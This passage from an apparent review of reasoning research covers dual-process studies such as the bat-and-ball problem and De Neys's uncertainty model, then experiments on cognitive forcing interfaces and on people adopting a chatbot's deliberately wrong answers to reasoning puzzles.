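Some of the problems, like the question about the accountants and the actors, set a stereotype against numbers, and the answer that fitted the numbers counted as correct. The others, like the argument about roses, set belief against logic.

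In one experiment, Bago and De Neys simply told people to answer quickly the first time. In another they allowed three seconds, about as long as other people had needed just to read the problem and click. In a third, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, and the fourth combined the time limit with the dots. The results were similar in all four:

| First answer, then final answer | Stereotype against numbers | Belief against logic |
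|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Of the final answers that were right, 74.8% on the stereotype problems and 87.6% on the logic problems had also been right at first. People corrected only about 15% of their wrong first answers on the stereotype problems and 11% on the logic problems. They also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on the stereotype problems and from 46% to 48% on the logic problems.

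With only two options, some right first answers must have been lucky guesses, but guessing cannot explain them all. Bago and De Neys also gave people easy versions of the problems, in which the tempting answer was correct. A guess is as likely to be wrong on an easy problem as right on a tricky one. So if people guessed equally often on both, lucky guesses on the tricky problems should be no more common than wrong first answers on the easy ones. But at most 10% of first answers were wrong on the easy stereotype problems and at most 27% on the easy logic problems, while 33% and 46% were right on the tricky versions.

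The low correction rates measure how often people corrected themselves when they had the chance, which may be much lower than how often deliberation succeeds once it starts. Participants could deliberate before their final answer but did not have to, and someone who felt sure could click the same option again. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to remember the dots until they had given their final answer.

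### How intuitive are the right first answers?

Bago and De Neys conclude that System 1 can produce logically correct answers, often called "logical intuitions". They cite earlier work in which Simon Handley and colleagues asked people only whether a conclusion was believable. People took longer and made more mistakes when the believable and logical answers differed, even though they had no reason to consider the logic.

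These intuitions may not involve much logic. De Neys (2023) acknowledges in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that people may be responding to surface features of an argument that tend to accompany validity. They would then get the experimenters' problems right without working out whether the conclusion follows, and might make mistakes when those features are misleading.

Researchers also disagree about how often people solve the bat-and-ball problem intuitively. Ball and Richardson's *Metareasoning* (2025) reports a 2019 finding by Bago and De Neys that most people who solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test after thinking had already solved them under time pressure or mental load. Andrew Meyer, who has studied the bat-and-ball problem with Shane Frederick, objects in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* that participants saw several versions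 of the problem and that many of the "intuitive" solutions came from later ones. By then, participants may have been quickly applying a method they had worked out earlier.

Think-aloud studies have not settled the matter. Ball and Richardson describe one by Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues, in which most people who solved the test's problems stated the right answer from the outset. In another, Nick Byrd and colleagues used verbal puzzles, such as what to light first in a dark room containing an oil lamp, a newspaper and wood (the match), and most correct answers did involve reflection. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* puts the rate of correct answers without reflection between about 20% and 80%, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

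### Keeping an answer that is plainly wrong

Meyer and Frederick tried to make people reconsider. Their 2023 paper, *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, according to its abstract, which *Now here’s a tour de force for ya* (2024) reproduces. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) gives the main figures, which come from several experiments:

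| What people saw with the problem | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 13% |
| A warning that many people miss this problem | 23% |
| A request to consider whether the correct answer could be right | 31% |
| The correct answer, with an instruction to enter it | 77% |

In other experiments, Meyer and Frederick told people that 10 cents was not the answer. This raised the share of correct answers by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many people still failed. Meyer and Frederick call people who answer 10 cents and then correct themselves "careless", and those who cannot or will not find the right answer even after the hint "hopeless". The careless group fits the default-interventionist model well, because they could solve the problem but did not start until somebody told them their answer was wrong.

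The most startling result, that 23% of people got the answer wrong after being told what to enter, is probably the least informative about reasoning. Copying a number takes almost no deliberation, so some of those people were presumably not reading or not trying. The same must be true of some people in the other groups. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) suggests that some may have been joking and that it would have been better to pay for correct answers, but describes this as an unlikely explanation for the results.

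Another of their experiments is better evidence that a first answer can distort later thinking. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. A second group worked out the prices from a version of the bat-and-ball problem, and most answered $100 and $10. According to Meyer, three-quarters of the people who gave that answer then tried to justify it by arguing that the prices differed by $100. They were probably not much worse at subtraction than the first group, since most people give the same wrong answer. Coming up with the answer themselves seems to have interfered with checking it.

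Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check their answers only roughly and accept one that is nearly right. If the bat costs $1 and the ball 10 cents, the difference is 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. If the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs only 60 cents more than the ball, the same careless subtraction gives a ball at 50 cents and a bat at 60 cents, and the difference of 10 cents is obviously not 60. As the price difference in the problem fell, people slowed down, and the share who solved it rose from 14% to 57%.

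According to this explanation, people often check answers but miss errors. A rough check catches only large errors, so a person can check every answer and still accept ones that are slightly wrong.

### What makes people start and stop?

Valerie Thompson proposed that people think again when a first answer does not feel right. Wim De Neys asks what could cause that doubt. If System 2 is triggered by a conflict between its answer and System 1's, it must have already produced its answer before it was triggered.

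De Neys's solution is that System 1 can produce both the right answer and the wrong one. In one example, you win a prize if you draw a red marble without looking, either from a small tray with 10 marbles, one of them red, or from a large tray with 100 marbles, nine of them red. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, but the large tray is tempting because it has more red marbles. Someone who learned about ratios at school may feel drawn to both trays at once.

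De Neys gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1, and defines uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two strengths. The person deliberates if *U* rises above a threshold, and stops when it falls below. Suppose the threshold is 0.7:

| Person's grasp of ratios | Pull of large tray | Pull of small tray | *U* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Picks the large tray at once |
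| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Deliberates |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Picks the small tray at once |

Deliberation then changes the strengths. The person in the middle row might work out the percentages, which lowers the strength of her intuition for the large tray to 0.2. Uncertainty falls to 0.6, and she picks the small tray. But she might instead tell herself that nine winning marbles must be better than one, which raises that strength to 1.0. Uncertainty again falls to 0.6, and she stops deliberating, now more confident in the wrong answer.

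The model explains why people can be right immediately, and why someone can have a slight doubt without acting on it. De Neys reports that people who fall for tricky problems usually take longer and feel less confident than they do on easy versions, although some studies have found no such difference. The doubt may be faint. In experiments by André Mata, described by Ball and Richardson, people were about as confident in their wrong answers to Cognitive Reflection Test problems as in their right answers to general knowledge questions.

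Burič tested Stanovich's related claim that people who know a rule well enough to apply it automatically detect conflicts more easily. He measured how often 196 people, under time pressure and mental load, solved simple problems that had no tempting wrong answer. Those who did better were not generally better at detecting conflict in problems that did have one; only one of the measures showed a link. Burič points out that a very strong correct intuition might leave no conflict to detect. De Neys's formula implies the same, since uncertainty is greatest when two intuitions are equally strong and falls when either dominates. A test for a steady increase could miss that pattern, but failing to find an increase is not evidence that the pattern exists.

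De Neys calls this a working model, and the formula needs more work. Two weak intuitions, each with a strength of 0.1, create as much uncertainty as two strong ones. He suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, so that weak conflicts matter less. But with that change, someone who has no intuitions because the problem is completely new to her would have zero uncertainty and never start to deliberate, when the model is supposed to predict that she would. No one can yet measure the strengths well enough to predict who will deliberate.

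The older theorists have accepted part of the criticism. In *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) concede that earlier work exaggerated how often System 2 overrides System 1 and how important this is, and they call De Neys's model a useful corrective. But they deny that recent theories of reasoning relied on the assumption that only System 2 can produce the logical answer.

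### Deliberating in defence of an answer

People can use System 2 to argue for what System 1 has already suggested, as Wason and Evans's participants did. Psychologists call this rationalisation. Because of it, a long delay and a detailed justification are poor evidence that someone considered that they might be wrong.

Belief bias may involve the same process. Time pressure has increased it in some experiments, but Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite others in which showing problems for less time did not. In some of the experiments they cite, giving people longer could even make them draw more conclusions that matched their beliefs. Thompson (2018) describes people who respected logic and probability under a very demanding deadline. If people can judge by logic quickly and by belief slowly, extra time does not necessarily favour logic. For example, someone judging an argument for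 a tax cut might use the extra time to recall why she likes tax cuts.

Deliberation can also produce mistakes. Ball and Richardson describe experiments by Mário Ferreira and colleagues in which participants guessed the profession of someone from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. Normally these numbers are a good reason to guess that the person is a lawyer. In some versions, however, psychologists had first picked two lawyers and two engineers to interview, which made the original numbers irrelevant. Participants often used them anyway, because they had learned a good rule without fully understanding when it applies.

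Good reasoners may be better at defending false beliefs. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued for something like this in politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), he and three colleagues showed 1,111 Americans the results of a fictitious study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. That means 75% of those who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, but the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest of the four numbers.

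People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. But when similar figures described cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, the numerate participants did much better if the correct conclusion suited their politics. The political divide was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers. Kahan argues that people with the skill to find the right answer use it selectively, looking for the flaw in a tempting answer only when they dislike that answer.

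Critics have questioned both the interpretation of this result and its robustness. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that experiments like this cannot easily separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. Someone who has read a lot of evidence that gun bans fail has good reason to double-check a table that seems to show one working, whatever her politics. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. People may well check unwelcome conclusions more carefully than welcome ones, but there is only weak evidence that being good at reasoning makes this worse.

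In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. They expect one-sided reasoning because a person trying to persuade somebody needs reasons for her own side and can leave the listener to find the objections. On this view, people who reason alone will tend to collect support for their first answer and would do better arguing with others.

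Results on the selection task fit this prediction. Few people solve it alone, but in a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about three-quarters of groups solved it after discussion. In a later experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own arguments as if somebody else had written them. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject bad ones than good ones. They could find flaws that they had not looked for when they made the arguments.

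These results are good evidence that people judge their own reasons leniently, but much weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. The theory also implies that people should be good at criticising a machine's answer, because it is somebody else's argument. The theory is consistent with over-reliance only if people first adopt the answer as their own, or see no reason to argue with the machine.

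### When thinking longer helps

Preventing deliberation generally makes people less accurate. In one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, which De Neys reviews, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that constraining deliberation lowered average accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%. That drop matters, though people still got more than half of the problems right.

Results from the bat-and-ball problem suggest why researchers can disagree about how much deliberation matters. Time limits and mental load greatly reduce the number of people who solve it, but according to Meyer, encouraging people to take longer has little effect. Both results make sense if some people deliberate without encouragement. A time limit stops them, while extra time doesn't help people who are satisfied with the intuitive answer of 10 cents or don't know how to find the right one.

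Deliberation seems to help people judge the news. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false headlines suited their politics. If people deliberated mainly to defend their political loyalties, the high scorers should have been more easily fooled by those headlines. The finding is only a correlation, but an experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) supports the same conclusion. They used the two-response procedure with headlines and found that deliberation reduced people's belief in the false ones but not in the true ones.

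Deliberation may help more with headlines than with logic puzzles because people usually know something relevant to the headline. Someone who reads that the Pope has endorsed a candidate for president can recall that popes don't normally do that. Most people recall nothing comparable when they read in a logic puzzle that roses need water.

People can also learn to have better first answers. De Neys describes promising results from training studies. In one, Esther Boissin and colleagues explained problems like the bat and the ball to participants, who were then right more often on their first, intuitive attempt. Practice without an explanation is less reliable. In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 100 versions of the problem. Those who learned to avoid the error were as likely to do so through immediate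 insight as through deliberation. Training is useful because it leaves less for deliberation to correct, but there is little evidence yet on how well it transfers to different kinds of problem.

### Is "think harder" good advice?

In an abstract on the page *What are attitudes?*, the psychologist Shira Elqayam writes that anyone who recommends more mental effort as a cure for error must assume that people have the mental resources to answer correctly, and that they err because they hold those resources back.

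Both assumptions hold for Meyer and Frederick's "careless" participants, because they solved the problem once they knew that 10 cents was wrong. The assumptions do not both hold for the "hopeless" participants, or for anyone who has never learned the relevant rule. Meyer and Frederick conclude that the people who most need to think more gain little from the extra thought that can be induced.

Even people with the right knowledge need a reason to doubt their answer. A general instruction to be careful gives them little reason, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers and doesn't indicate which to reconsider. Suppose a pharmacist's software recommends ten times the usual dose of a common drug. If she knows the usual dose and the figure looks odd to her, she will probably catch the mistake with a moment's thought. If the drug is new to her, the figure will look as plausible after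 five minutes of thought as it did at first, and she would do better to look up the dose.

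## Do interfaces that make people think reduce over-reliance?

Some of these interfaces do reduce over-reliance, at least in short experiments. Software can make a person answer before it shows a suggestion, or hold the suggestion back for half a minute. These features are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. In several experiments they have made people less likely to follow wrong advice. They have not always made people more accurate overall, because people may also reject some right advice. It is unclear whether these features work by engaging System 2.

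### From the clinic to the screen

The idea comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" for doctors in 2003. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) contrast forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, with educational strategies, which teach doctors about common errors in advance. A forcing function might be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a requirement to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor about to diagnose a strained muscle might first have to record why it is not a heart attack. Buçinca and colleagues conclude from the medical research that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

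Not every medical trial has shown a benefit. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave doctors and medical students ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of the participants had to complete a checklist called SLOW, with questions about whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Participants who used the checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. The checklist also did not significantly increase the time they took (1,472 seconds in total, against 1,359).

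The trial was small, with usable data from 76 people instead of the planned 168 or so. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so a large benefit is unlikely. Yet doctors who used the checklist in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more accurate and thoughtful.

O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people in the trial clicked through the checklist without thinking. Skitka's students could likewise ignore the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and it did not reduce their errors, although teaching them about those errors beforehand did. Displaying a prompt can't make people think. It is easier to withhold the advice, at least for a while, so that they have nothing to copy, and Buçinca and colleagues built their designs around that.

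### Finding the carbohydrates

In an online study, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so a guess had a 10% chance of finding the carbohydrate source and a 1% chance of getting both choices right.

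A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace, and it was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. For example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. Anyone who looked at the picture had a fair chance of noticing the error.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation giving the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. One version also showed the AI's confidence level when it was unsure. The researchers compared these ordinary explanations with three forcing designs. In the first, participants answered and could then revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

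| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed its choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: full decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: found the carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: full decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the source more than three times as often as people with ordinary explanations. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing designs and ordinary explanations produced about the same accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

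### What happens when the advice is right?

We can also calculate from the table how people did when the AI was right. It was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so people with ordinary explanations must have found the source in about (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72% of the other meals. The same calculation gives 67% for people with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, which happened three times as often. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the designs as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

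In general, suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and that forcing adds *G* points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs *L* points when it is right. Forcing improves overall accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*G* > *aL*, or equivalently *a* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Here the threshold is 19 ÷ 24, or about 79%. The simulated AI's accuracy was just under that, which is why the two groups were almost equally accurate. If the gain and loss stayed the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. Forcing might still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice, as it might with drug doses.

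These are rough figures, based on rounded averages, and the gain and loss would probably change with a different AI or task.

### Do people dislike being forced?

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design reduces over-reliance and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant.

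The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who did well when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and like the system less. However, they gave these ratings after using each design, so some may have disliked the AI because they had caught its mistakes. In that case, their low ratings wouldn't show that the design itself was unpleasant.

People's dislike of interfaces that make them think matters more outside an experiment, where they can switch a feature off or use another product. An interviewee in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, predicts that professionals in medicine or law may accept some friction, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. Professionals have limits too. A radiologist who had to wait 30 seconds for advice on each of 100 images would spend 50 minutes waiting.

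### Who benefits?

If forcing works by making people deliberate, those who enjoy effortful thinking might make better use of it. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants at the median score on a short Need for Cognition questionnaire and compared the results when the AI was wrong:

| Ordinary explanations → forcing | High Need for Cognition | Low Need for Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
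| Full decision right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |
| Followed the AI's choice of source | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |

Both groups became significantly better at finding the source, but only the high scorers became significantly better at the full decision. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing people to think could therefore widen the gap between those who enjoy thinking and those who do not. That is possible, but they tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the gains differ. The gains in finding the source were similar (21 and 17 points).

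In the last row, people with a high Need for Cognition followed the wrong advice more often than low scorers when given ordinary explanations. This is surprising because Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that people with a low Need for Cognition are more likely to over-rely on AI. Low scorers made more mistakes of their own (38%, against 16% for high scorers), perhaps because they were paying less attention to the whole task, including the AI.

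Other studies have not settled whether the trait matters. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental workload between high and low scorers who judged loan applications with an AI's help. But *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that high scorers benefited more from an AI's explanations.

That paper also tested a subtler kind of forcing, in which people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If people mainly needed a push to think harder, we might expect partial explanations to work better. Full explanations may have helped because answers to these tasks are easy to check when the reasoning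 is laid out.

### Answering before the chatbot does

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improve appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study for it and describe the results of interventions overall as mixed. More recent experiments have tried cognitive forcing with text from language models.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. A panel of experts judged the recommendations, which were drafted with GPT-4 and edited by the researcher, to be right in half of the scenarios and misleading in the other half. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished his work. The misleading recommendation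 treated his silence as a lack of engagement and emphasised calling on students at random.

One group answered before seeing the recommendation, and another saw it first:

| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: plan and reason both right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied both from the AI | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right advice: plan and reason both right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

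Answering first raised accuracy by 16 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by only 1 point when the advice was right. On those averages, it would improve accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 94% of the time, a much higher threshold than in the meal experiment. But the loss could be larger, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect with right advice runs from 40% lower odds of a correct answer to 13% higher odds.

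People who answered before seeing the AI's advice were still willing to change their answers. They switched from wrong to right in about 20% of the cases with right advice, and from right to wrong in about 10% of the cases with misleading advice. With misleading advice, they did about as well as a third group that had no AI, while people who saw the AI's advice first did worse.

The participants who saw the AI's recommendation first were also prompted to reread the scenario and reminded that they could change their answer. Nearly half of their final answers still matched the misleading recommendation in full. The prompt may have helped a little, but its effect can't be isolated because everyone in this group received it. It was clearly less effective than having people answer first.

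### Questions about the AI's plan

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is harder when the AI is doing a longer piece of work. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report would have to draft it herself first, leaving little reason to use the chatbot. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for over-reliance have been tested on decisions with right and wrong options, while people who write with AI want to work without interruption.

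In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking people questions after the AI had done its work. They showed 214 participants an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, along with a draft based on the plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no questions.

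Participants who examined assumptions over-relied least, and the paper recommends that design. But the only group they differed from significantly was the "what if" group, which over-relied most. No forcing design differed significantly from having no questions, so the experiment does not show that any of them reduced over-reliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. In that analysis, examining assumptions roughly halved the odds of judging a plan correctly, compared with having no questions. It also found that people did better on plans with errors than on plans without them, whereas the raw figures show the opposite. Both contradictions would disappear if the researchers had accidentally coded right judgments as wrong.

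Participants' opinions did not indicate what worked. They rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either alone, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Doctors had been similarly positive about SLOW.

### Does the effect wear off?

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how the interfaces affect over-reliance in long-term use. The meal experiment took people 15 minutes on average, while a doctor might use one piece of software for years.

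The effect may fade. Someone who has to enter an answer before seeing the AI's may learn to type anything that unlocks it. *Who Does What?* cites some research finding that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who start ignoring warnings when there are too many. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study that used coloured highlights to mark doubtful or disputed claims. People skimmed the text when there was too little friction, and too much became a burden.

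Buçinca and colleagues recommend interrupting people only when they are likely to need it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment that tracked how much users trusted an AI. Making them pause when their trust was high reduced over-reliance and improved their final decisions. When their trust was low, the researchers showed a 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation, hoping that people would reject good advice less often, but it did not help. The effect of a delay seems to depend on how much people already trust the AI.

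Timing an interruption well requires some estimate of when the person is about to make a mistake. High trust is only a rough guide, because a user may trust the AI for good reason. The AI's confidence is another possible guide, but Rastogi and colleagues had little success using it to decide who should get extra time.

### Thinking harder, or seeing less of the advice?

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that all three of Buçinca and colleagues' designs initially withhold the recommendation. Besides changing how much people think, the designs therefore change when people see advice, and sometimes whether they see it. A participant who never clicked the button for advice was in effect working without AI, and would not have followed its mistaken advice even without thinking any harder.

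The results of the meal experiment allow a rough check on this. Suppose the only effect of forcing was that people ignored the AI in some of their decisions. To find the source in 27% of the meals where the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it about 46% of the time (0.46 × 49 + 0.54 × 8 ≈ 27). They would then have found the source in only about 50% of all meals (0.46 × 42 + 0.54 × 56), but they found it in 57%. Although the averages are imprecise, this suggests that people used the advice selectively rather than just ignoring it some of the time.

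People can be selective about an AI's advice without much deliberation. Someone who has 30 seconds to look at a plate may see at a glance that the rice should be replaced. If the AI then suggests replacing the carrots, she already has a conflicting answer. In the dual-process explanation of over-reliance, people accept bad advice because nothing else in their minds contradicts it. Cognitive forcing might work just by letting them form an intuition before they see the AI's answer, but they could also anchor on that intuition.

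Participants' ratings give little sign of extra effort. People found the meal task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84 out of 5) and with ordinary explanations (2.86). Yan's trainee teachers were also about as confident in their wrong answers whether or not they had answered first. Neither measure directly tests deliberation. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, note that no simple test exists and propose developing a questionnaire. But people often describe their own thinking inaccurately, as when the pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

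A more direct test would make some people count backwards during the 30-second wait. If waiting helps because people use the time to work on the problem, counting should remove most of the benefit. If those who count resist wrong advice as well as those who only wait, the delay must help in some other way, perhaps by making the AI seem slow or unsure.

Some interventions reduce the influence of bad advice without requiring people to think more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which answers with sources were associated with less over-reliance, even though people seldom clicked on the sources. They suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their contents.

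The wording of the advice can matter too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the AI instead supplied a descriptive flag, with no recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased, even though they didn't have to wait, answer first or complete a checklist. Because a flag is easy to disregard, it might also help less when the AI is right.

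## What happens when a chatbot can answer the reasoning problem?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a tricky reasoning problem adopt its answer, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, showed this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* using the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. They call the behaviour "cognitive surrender" and argue that psychologists need a third system to explain it. Their experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's mistakes lower people's accuracy, but weaker evidence that the people who followed it had stopped thinking. The experiments also give little reason to add a third system to Systems 1 and 2.

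### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven CRT problems. Shaw and Nave had adapted these from reworded versions that fewer people would recognise. Participants with access to AI had a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o beside each problem, which they could ignore or use to discuss anything they liked. If they asked about the problem in front of them, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

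In the first experiment, 359 people worked on reasoning problems in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Counting problems on which they never consulted it, people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

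Default-interventionist theory predicts this if the chatbot supplies the default answer and people seldom override it. The experiment also made conflict unlikely, because someone who first thinks of 10 cents and then sees the chatbot recommend 10 cents has no reason to feel that anything is wrong.

That match between the intuition and the advice makes the 79.8% hard to interpret, because many people would have given the tempting answer without the chatbot. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points (45.8 − 31.5) across all problems, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people consulted it, the loss per consultation was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 consultations that produced wrong advice, about 80 people gave the chatbot's answer, but only about 27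 would otherwise have answered correctly. Most of the others would probably have been wrong anyway.

Losing 27 right answers in 100 is still a lot, but by the same calculation, right advice added about 46 points per consultation. Taking right and wrong advice together, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

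GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026. Shaw and Nave dictated its mistakes, so its age matters little to how people responded to them. Its age matters more when applying the results to everyday use, because newer chatbots rarely fail puzzles this simple. Their users will see fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

### Does a deadline make people follow wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every problem except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. The deadline lowered accuracy on the problem without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, as dual-process theory predicts. It also lowered accuracy on the problems with the chatbot, from 51.9% to 38.9%.

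The theory also predicts that people in a hurry will accept more wrong advice, but people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 72.3% of the time with the deadline and 74.6% of the time without. The theory could still be right if most people who ask a chatbot are not deliberating anyway, because a deadline would then have little deliberation to prevent. In that case, however, the deadline does not test the theory.

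A pooled analysis of all three experiments gives the theory more support. Shaw and Nave sorted the consultations that produced wrong advice by whether the person followed it, rejected it and found the right answer, or rejected it and was still wrong. Under time pressure, the share of successful rejections fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, and the share of failed ones rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The odds of following the chatbot instead of correcting it were about three times as high, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88. Most of the fall in successful rejections was offset by the rise in failed ones, so the deadline seems to have made problems harder to solve more than it made wrong answers easier to accept.

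Shaw and Nave scored unfinished problems as wrong, which complicates the comparison because someone who runs out of time cannot give the chatbot's answer. That may be why people under time pressure also followed correct advice less often (67.4%, against 80.3%). If so, they were more willing to accept a wrong answer than the 72.3% suggests.

The results under the deadline also show why people might want to ask the chatbot. Participants who used it at most once solved 34% of the problems under the deadline. Those who used it more often solved 71% when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. Participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

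### Payment and feedback

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had solved it. Among those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the rewards and feedback raised the share who rejected its answer from 20.0% to 42.3%.

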